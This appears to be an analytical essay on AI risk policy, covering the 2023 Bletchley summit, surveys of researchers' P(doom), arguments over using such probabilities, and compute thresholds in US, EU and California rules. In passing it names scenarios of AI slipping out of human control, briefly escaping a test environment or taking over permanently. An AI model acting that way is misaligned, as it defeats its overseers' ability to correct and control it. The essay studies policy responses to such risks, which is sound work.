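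The word "frontier" limited what the meeting covered. A program that wrongly rejects job applicants may be doing harm today, but it is far from the frontier. The word also made the few companies that build frontier models indispensable guests. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thought this was part of the word's appeal.

Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 2024 that people should stop using the term "frontier AI". She says that people who see AI as an existential risk spread the term through the British taskforce and summit, and that it feeds hype and draws attention away from other harms. She also objects to the metaphor because settlers called land a frontier when other people already lived there.

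Anderljung and his colleagues singled out these models because dangerous abilities can appear in them without warning, developers may be unable to prevent misuse after release, and copies can spread quickly. Governments could not check any of this for themselves in 2023. Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could at least appeal to existing discrimination law.

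That is a sound case for a public laboratory that tests new models. It is a weaker case for calling a meeting about those models the AI Safety Summit. Helfrich is right on this point, since the name suggests that the rest of AI is safe or somebody else's concern.

It is also hard to tell which models count as frontier models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines them as those that "match or exceed" the abilities of "today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. If "today" means November 2023, many ordinary commercial models now qualify. If it means the current date, a model stops qualifying when its rivals overtake it, even though it is no safer than before.

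### What governments signed at Bletchley

The delegations met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration began with AI's benefits, then called a long list of issues, including fairness, bias and privacy, "critically important". It turned to frontier AI only after that, naming deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as risks. Its particular concerns were cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI's power to amplify disinformation. The worst outcome it mentioned was "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

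| Text (2023) | Worst outcome | Cause | Likelihood | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Loss of control of civilisation | A race to build systems that nobody understands | No estimate | Six-month pause, then new regulators |
| Extinction statement, May | Extinction | None given | No estimate | "A global priority" |
| Sunak's speech, October | Humanity loses control of AI completely | "Super intelligence" | "Most unlikely" | Testing by a public institute |
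| Bletchley Declaration, November | Catastrophic harm | Misuse or failures of control | "Potential" | Shared research and national policies |

The governments named some of the causes that the extinction statement had left out, but they described a milder outcome. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, graded the wording "maybe B+" and observed that it didn't mention an AI takeover or everyone dying. The omission was probably diplomatic. Campaigners who drew up an international appeal for "red lines" on AI in 2025 deliberately left out extinction because they believed most heads of state would otherwise refuse to sign.

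People who wanted governments to deal with existing harms could cite the declaration's earlier paragraphs, but its plan of action covers only frontier risks. The signatories made non-binding promises to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop their own policies, recognising that their approaches might differ.

### Why Britain took up the cause

Kingdon's three streams are easy to find in Britain in 2023. The success of ChatGPT, followed by the open letters, turned AI into a recognised problem. Researchers in Cambridge, Oxford and London had proposals ready. Sunak wanted Britain to lead, and Verdict reported in June that he had just declared a mission to make it a global home of AI regulation. He also had a £100 million taskforce, which had no permanent chair until Hogarth arrived.

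Politico said in September 2023 that a network of advisers with ties to effective altruism had pushed existential risk up the agenda. Three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, had money from donors linked to the movement. Krueger, who had received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, joined the taskforce as a researcher. Matt Clifford, who advised the taskforce and prepared the summit for Sunak, had told an effective altruism conference in June that people who cared about AI safety should look for jobs in government. The government disputed the movement's influence and said Clifford was not one of its core members.

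The connections are real, but the article overstates what effective altruists have in common. It says they broadly want superintelligent AI "at all costs", even though it links the organisers of the pause letter to the same movement. The timing is also consistent with other causes. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told Politico that groups like his had lobbied the government for years. He was not sure they had become any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse.

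ChatGPT's success cannot be the whole explanation either. Ministers still treated existential risk as a remote possibility in the white paper they published four months after its release, and a popular chatbot might just as easily have led to a summit on jobs or copyright. Britain's diplomatic ambitions explain why it held a summit, and may also explain part of the subject. The European Union was already writing a general AI law, and Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could offer something else. Sunak boasted of his government's "privileged access" to the companies' models.

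The advisers' influence is clearest in the details. They or their close associates supplied the term "frontier AI", much of the taskforce's early expertise and the idea that a government should test models for catastrophic abilities. But the companies' leaders were giving Sunak similar warnings in person, and he cited those warnings as his reason for acting. Without any effective altruists on his staff, Sunak might still have held an AI summit in 2023, though probably with a different list of risks.

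### The institute after the summit

Two products of the summit outlasted Sunak's government, which lost office in July 2024. The first, according to his ministers' account in UK Parliament records, was a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who had signed both open letters. The report became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025.

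The other was the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. Sunak had promised that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Despite the new name, the institute has continued to study loss of control, one of the fears of 2023, and to fund research on alignment. It also still tests frontier models, some of them before release.

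The original taskforce's economic aims now belong to a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. Ministers introduced it in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* and gave it the job of finding opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

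## The probability of extinction as a number for policymakers

The extinction statement of May 2023 didn't estimate how likely extinction was, but campaigners were already saying that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. That claim was based on 162 people's answers to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers about the future of their field.

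Members of the AI safety community use the term P(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. By the end of 2023, the US Senate majority leader was asking his guests for their P(doom).

### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people who had papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (about 17 percent) replied. The questionnaire was long, so the organisers gave each person a random subset of the questions.

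In one question, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported a median of 5 percent for the worst outcome, though 48 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance and 25 percent gave it none.

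"Extremely bad" could mean something short of extinction, so AI Impacts added two more specific questions. In the first, 149 people estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and their median answer was 5 percent. In the second, 162 people estimated the chance that this would happen through "human inability to control" advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent.

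One person could not consistently hold both views, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction and so cannot be more likely to cause it than all of the ways together. Grace noticed the inconsistency and suggested that it arose because the two questions went to different people, and the median answer in both groups was close to the boundary between 5 and 10 percent. With a few different respondents, the famous figure might have been 5 percent.

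### How 81 answers became half the field

Of the 162 people who answered the question about control, 81 gave a probability of 10 percent or more. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* describes how this result spread. Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who campaigns against harmful technology, made it a main argument in a popular talk. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, repeated it in *Time*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari used it in the *New York Times*.

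| Version | The claim | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | A median of 10 percent, among 162 people, for extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control | |
| Harris | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction through loss of control | The number of answers, the response rate, and disempowerment |
| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI | Loss of control as the cause |
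| Harari | More than 700 top academics had answered the question | The difference between returning the questionnaire and answering this question |

Each speaker shortened the claim a little for the public. But leaving out disempowerment matters, because a respondent might have been thinking of a future in which people survive and machines make all the important decisions. Tegmark's version was the least accurate because it left out the loss of control, and so described AI Impacts' other question, for which the median was half as high.

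AI Impacts put the question to only some of the survey's respondents, so Sundin's correction understates the response rate when he divides 162 by 4,271 to get 4 percent. The fairer figure is the 17 percent who replied to the survey at all. The 162 answers would also be enough for a rough estimate if they came from a random sample of the field, in which case the true share giving a probability of 10 percent or more would probably lie between 42 and 58 percent. But the sample may not have been random, because more than 3,500 of the people contacted never replied, and they may have worried less, or more, than those who did.

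The organisers had expected this objection. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the invitation described the topic very broadly, without mentioning risk, and that most respondents were offered money ($50 in the final round). Both measures should have brought in people with no particular fear of AI. They make a heavily skewed sample less likely, but they do not show what the researchers who did not respond thought.

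The same survey could have supplied different headlines. Sundin remarks that campaigners could equally have announced a 50 percent chance of paradise. On the question with five outcomes, the average probability was 24 percent for the best outcome and 14 percent for the worst. The average for the worst was nearly three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. One respondent in five gave an extremely good future a probability of at least 50 percent, compared with one in eleven for an extremely bad future.

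### Larger surveys and other questions

AI Impacts ran a much bigger survey in 2023. It invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent or more. A result from this many people is less likely to be due to chance than the earlier one from 162. But only about 14 percent of those invited replied, a slightly lower share than the year before, so it remained unclear whether the rest would have answered similarly.

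Critics also objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to fill in the questionnaire after reading it. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, and he doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis before giving a number. Tim van Erven, a researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out that AI Impacts had not drawn on the main conferences on ethics and AI. Critics also noted that some of the group's money came from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism.

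Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, answered that it matters whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously and that at least one survey should measure this. She added that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against expecting extinction. Her first point is sound. The survey supports the claim that concern about extinction is not confined to a few eccentrics, but it gives much less support to any particular percentage.

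The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. It concluded that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can worry most about disinformation and still give extinction a 5 percent probability when asked for a number. An official who has seen only one of the two surveys would get a poor idea of what researchers think.

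Opinion may also have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. That is a view about policy, which somebody could hold for reasons unrelated to extinction, so it cannot be converted into a P(doom).

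### Schumer's question

In December 2023 Chuck Schumer held his eighth forum on AI, which was about risk. *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, published by Axios, reports that he began by asking everybody for their P(doom), according to people in the room. One participant found it "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but would not tell Axios his own number.

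The choice of guests largely determined the average, and it makes the spread unsurprising. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists fifteen outside participants. They included Yoshua Bengio and the chief executive of MIRI, but also a partner in Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, the head of a robotics company, and Andrew Ng, an investor and AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of extinction.

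Schumer may never have seen AI Impacts' survey, and there is little sign that the answers changed what he did. He said afterwards that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected. His colleague Mike Rounds spoke of five or six possible bills but would not name any. On the scale from reading a model to making it binding, officials had got as far as repeating P(doom).

Policymakers did not always mean the same thing by P(doom). Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15 percent and presented this as a form of techno-optimism, though most people would not be optimistic about a technology with a roughly one-in-seven chance of ending civilisation.

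The gap between the two ways of interpreting such a number became much more public in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm. The article compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

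Campaigners had drawn the same comparison from the 2022 survey. Sundin replied that there was no aircraft, not even a blueprint, so asking researchers about superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. That reply is less convincing now, after what Axios calls "breathtaking leaps" over the past year in AI's autonomy and its usefulness for AI research. The comparison is still flawed, however, because aircraft manufacturers can count crashes, while there are no human extinctions to count.

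Senators continued to seek advice on the subject. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Sanders arranged an hour-long briefing by three experts, including Tegmark, for 16 September 2026.

### What security officials think

Officials have now given their own numbers. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 American national security specialists to take a survey, and 111 completed it between April and July. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, including retired generals and former senior National Security Council staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It found respondents through its professional networks and suggestions from those contacts, and paid them $150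 each. It acknowledges that people already interested in AI risk may be overrepresented.

The answers depended heavily on which disaster the question described:

| Event | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33 percent; 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more |
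| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents put it below 1 percent |

"Outside human control" could mean a program briefly escaping its test environment or a permanent takeover, which probably explains much of the gap between the estimates in the first and last rows. Even on the first question, answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, covered the survey under a headline about humans losing control. The headline was accurate, but someone who read only the headline would not learn that most of the same people thought extinction very unlikely.

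One result lost its qualifications almost as quickly as AI Impacts' figure had. The researchers asked what level of catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, and compared each person's limit with that person's own estimate of the risk. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of those, 45 percent placed the risk in a higher band than their limit and 16 percent placed both in the same band, so 61 percent put the risk "at or above" the acceptable level. The executive summary mentions that this covers only those who answered both questions. The foreword, by the institute's chief executive and a retired general, refers to "a majority of respondents", although 61 percent of 56 is 34 people, less than a third of the 111 respondents. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, says only that "61%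 felt" this way.

The foreword compares the project to the work of the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's colleagues could calculate how nuclei react, but the specialists of 2026 had no such theory of what an advanced AI system would do.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the extinction statement, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they first argue that government restrictions need a legitimate basis. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them an explanation, and it can't rely on experts' guess of 10 percent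 unless someone can show where that number came from.

Narayanan and Kapoor find only two sound ways to derive a probability. A forecaster can count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and the extinction of other animals and the Industrial Revolution are poor evidence of whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Or the forecaster can reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine the two methods for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size increases, and can work out how big an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability based on neither similar cases nor a theory is a feeling "dressed up" as a number.

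Forecasters disagree widely about the probability of extinction from AI, even after months of debate. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting political and economic events, and paid them to persuade one another over several months. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters, and few of them changed their minds. In a later study the institute compared people who were concerned about AI with sceptics. The concerned group put the risk at 25 percent, 250 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.1 percent.

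Narayanan and Kapoor show that a group's forecasting record is little help in deciding whether to trust its estimates for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event, and a second also knows it but never reports less than 1 percent. If the true chance is one in a million, the second overstates it ten-thousandfold. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the second loses at most about a hundredth of a point on each of those events, or a ten-thousandth of a point averaged over all events. That difference is so small compared with the effect of luck that an observer would need something like a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably who was better.

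Under the same rule, the penalty for the opposite mistake has no limit. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives a score of minus infinity if it happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has some reason to give a higher probability. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to go into AI research or forecasting.

An inflated probability of extinction can strongly affect the result of a cost-benefit calculation. A 1 percent risk of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which on paper would justify almost any precaution, including a halt to AI development.

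Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that policymakers cannot avoid judgments about the future, and that if they refuse to use numbers they will use words, which are worse. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "almost certainly not" meant as percentages, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

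She also thinks forecasts are most useful when people revise them. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10 percent, and then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the first person had thought such an attack very unlikely, he might raise his estimate tenfold, while the second, who had expected one, would hardly change his. They have then learned which events would bring their estimates closer together. She points to Metaculus, where the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before Russia invaded, while some published commentary still ruled an invasion out.

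Forecasting the war in Ukraine is a weak precedent for forecasting extinction. Wars are common enough to compare, and the Metaculus forecast could be checked within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasts of that kind for questions such as AI's effect on jobs. Hickman is more persuasive about changes in a forecast than about its level. An official who learns that an attack on the grid would greatly raise the sceptics' estimates of the risk knows what to watch for, even if neither side's starting figure deserves any trust. Forecasters have begun to make conditional estimates like this. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated in May and June 2026 how likely various harms were under different rates of AI progress, including harms much smaller than extinction, such as losses from cybercrime. Some of those forecasts will be settled soon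 enough for the forecasters to learn from the results.

### A die with three hidden faces

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Georgetown think tank CSET, suspects that part of the quarrel comes from using one number for several purposes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he asks what anyone can say about the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when only three faces are visible, one with a star and two blank.

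Only one of the six faces certainly has a star, so the evidence in favour, which Lohn calls the belief, is 1/6. Two faces certainly have none, which leaves four that might, so the plausibility is 4/6. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable guess at the probability is 1/3, assuming the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Somebody who thought each hidden face equally likely to be starred or blank would say 5/12. The belief and the plausibility would stay the same, because they depend only on the visible faces.

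For AI, Lohn asks experts to divide their judgment into three parts that add up to one: evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). The three measures follow directly:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The die comes out as 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Experts who give the same probability can have very different reasons for it, as Lohn's invented cases show:

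| | For (belief) | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks she knows everything relevant | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert who thinks she knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Member of the concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

The first two experts would both tell a Senate forum "25 percent". A senator who believed the first would have grounds for drastic action now, because further study would not change that expert's answer. The senator would learn from the second that hardly anyone has looked at the other faces of the die, and might sensibly begin by paying for tests and research, perhaps with some cheap precautions in the meantime.

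The people in the last two rows give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, but they agree exactly on how much evidence there is for a catastrophe. They disagree about how much evidence there is against one, and about how much they don't know. Real members of the two groups probably also differ on the evidence for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct, and to long chains of theoretical argument. The sceptics distrusted such chains and expected sweeping changes to come slowly. A policymaker who saw only the figures 0.1 percent and 25 percent could not tell where the two groups disagree or why.

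Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He acknowledges that the three parts are still guesses and that combining several experts' guesses is difficult. If one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe, another is 20 percent certain, and both attribute the remainder to ignorance, their combined belief is 32 percent and the plausibility is 100 percent. If both instead count the remainder against catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3 or 4 percent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst applies.

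Plausibility could also be misused in the way AI Impacts' median was. It is high for almost any event that people know little about, and Lohn himself expects that the values for AI will be "alarmingly large" and could motivate more aggressive policy. A campaigner could truthfully report that an expert finds extinction 99.7 percent plausible and leave out the 0.1 percent of evidence in its favour.

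## Training compute as a legal measure of danger

Several governments have used training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train a model, to decide which AI models need official attention, though none has written a P(doom) into law. The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Less than six weeks later, negotiators in Brussels settled on 10^25 for the European Union's AI Act.

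### From arithmetic to danger

A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers call its prediction error the loss. As developers use more compute to train bigger models on more data, the loss falls in a regular way that "scaling laws" describe. Models with a lower loss can usually do more, which may also make them more harmful, because criminals can misuse them for more things and more people come to depend on them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, rely on this chain of reasoning to defend the use of compute in law, but they concede that none of its links is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

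The first link is the most reliable, and the second is less steady. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests mark answers as either right or wrong. The last link is the least reliable, because the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

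Each imperfect step between compute and risk weakens the correlation between them. Nobody has measured the correlations at the three steps, but suppose each were 0.8, the relationships were linear, and compute affected risk only through these steps. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

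Compute still appeals to regulators for practical reasons. A company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists. The firm that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing how the model works. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

### Counting the operations

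Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the model's prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

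6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists the training compute Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B alongside the totals for other well-known models. Meta's total is nearly four times the European threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", while Biden's order did not require Meta to report the model.

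The total can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take about a thousand chips to reach the European threshold in a year, and about ten thousand to reach the American one. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so a company would need more of them.

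In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted the two thresholds into dollars. He assumed that a company used the newer H100 chip, which can do about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second, and got 40 percent of that speed in practice, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour per chip. He assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip and added 50 percent to allow for training runs going wrong.

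| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours needed | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $6.94 million | $69.4 million |
| Cost with the allowance for problems | $10.4 million | $104 million |

Clark estimated that training with 10^26 operations on the older A100 chip would cost $119 million, not including salaries and earlier experiments. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but that many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

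### Who chose the figures

The American figure appeared in July 2023 as an example in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the policy proposal that came before Sunak's advisers that summer. In it, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) asked how a regulator could tell which models might be dangerous. They suggested that one "simple approach" would be to cover any foundation model that had used more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. They did not think any existing model was dangerous enough to need such rules, so it made sense to choose a figure above all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Frontier AI Regulation* also warns that, for any fixed threshold, the chance that a model below it is dangerous will rise over time.

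Three months later, Biden's order used the same number as the threshold for its reporting duties. Companies also had to describe how they would protect models above the threshold from theft. The order set a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological data. It let the Commerce Department revise the figures but did not explain them. RAND staff helped draft this part of the order, but that does not show who chose the number. It may have come from the July paper, but anyone looking for a round number just above GPT-4's training compute would probably have chosen the same one.

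More of the European threshold's history is documented. RCG's *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, from a Spanish-speaking group that studies global catastrophes, urged negotiators to set the threshold at 10^24, which only seven models then exceeded. On 28 November 2023 Spain, which was chairing the talks between EU governments, circulated a draft with a threshold of 10^26. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains that threshold and a second test that would cover any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The deal of 8 December set the compute threshold at 10^25 and made the number of business users one of several factors for the European Commission to consider.

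*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the deal, reports that negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. It traces the idea of using compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung worked, and to the July paper. It does not explain why the figure fell tenfold in ten days.

The Spanish draft may help explain why the threshold was lowered from 10^26 to 10^25. It defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4 plainly met that definition in November 2023, but it and every other model on the market were well below 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 made it consistent with the definition. Heim and Koessler similarly think the final law reflects the EU's aim of covering models at the frontier, while the United States wanted early notice of models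 beyond it.

In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft State Senator Scott Wiener's safety bill, Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. To justify the threshold, Wiener wrote to critics that it would exclude many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, because developers had already tested existing models for highly hazardous capabilities. The $100 million is close to Clark's estimate of $104 million, so at 2024 prices the two tests would have covered much the same models. As chips got cheaper, the cost test would have become the stricter one and exempted small companies that crossed the compute threshold.

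The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

### Operations per second

While Newsom was still deciding, the Associated Press tried to explain the threshold to the public. Its report, which ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the figure as 10^26 operations "per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second. In both the order and the bill, the threshold was the total number of operations over the whole of training, not a rate.

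Mistaking total operations for operations per second would have made the law apply to no company. A computer that could do 10^26 operations per second would need about 320 billion A100 chips, or roughly 40 for every person on Earth.

It is easy to confuse the total number of operations used in training with the number a computer performs per second. Engineers write "FLOPS" for operations per second, and many people write "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP. Biden's order also contained a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, which did use a rate per second. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the correct total in its main text, but a footnote defines the unit as a measure of a computer's speed.

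The AP's error probably did little practical damage, because companies' lawyers read the statute. But a newspaper reader could not have meaningfully compared the figure with a real model. As with AI Impacts' survey on extinction, people repeated the number accurately but misstated what it measured.

The same report quotes Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's business partner, who misread the threshold in a different way, as a cap on model size. He asked what would happen if curing cancer needed a model of size 10^26, and objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". Neither the order nor the bill set a maximum. Both used the figure to decide which developers had extra duties, and a company that met them could train as large a model as it could afford.

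### A measure of risk or a first filter

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, became the best-known critic of the compute threshold in it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that such thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she ran the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing its figure over a higher or lower one.

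Hooker's main argument is that the relationship between compute and capability changes too fast for a fixed threshold. She points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performed worse than Llama 3 8B, which has only 8 billion. The comparison exaggerates the difference in compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of thumb. Meta used about 15 trillion for the smaller model, which gives 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon therefore had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker's argument, because Falcon performed worse despite using more compute. She attributes such results to better data and training methods.

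Hooker also thinks the thresholds target the wrong models. When she wrote, no released model had crossed the American threshold, and only a handful had crossed the European one. Yet larger models already tended to produce more toxic text and leak more private data at levels of compute far below either threshold. She wanted governments to say which future risks justified concentrating their few technical staff on models that mostly did not exist. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on her essay, also warns that safety staff could have less time for present problems.

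Training compute can be counted in more than one way, which leaves room to manoeuvre around a threshold. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The AI Act also includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. She proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one adjusted each year to reflect the models released, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

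Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, answered her in August 2024. They agree that compute is a crude proxy and that the figures will need updating, but they think she misdescribes how the laws use it. In their account, a threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out a few models for closer examination, much as American environmental officials first check whether a pollutant exceeds some concentration and only then do a full risk assessment. Tests of what the model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs.

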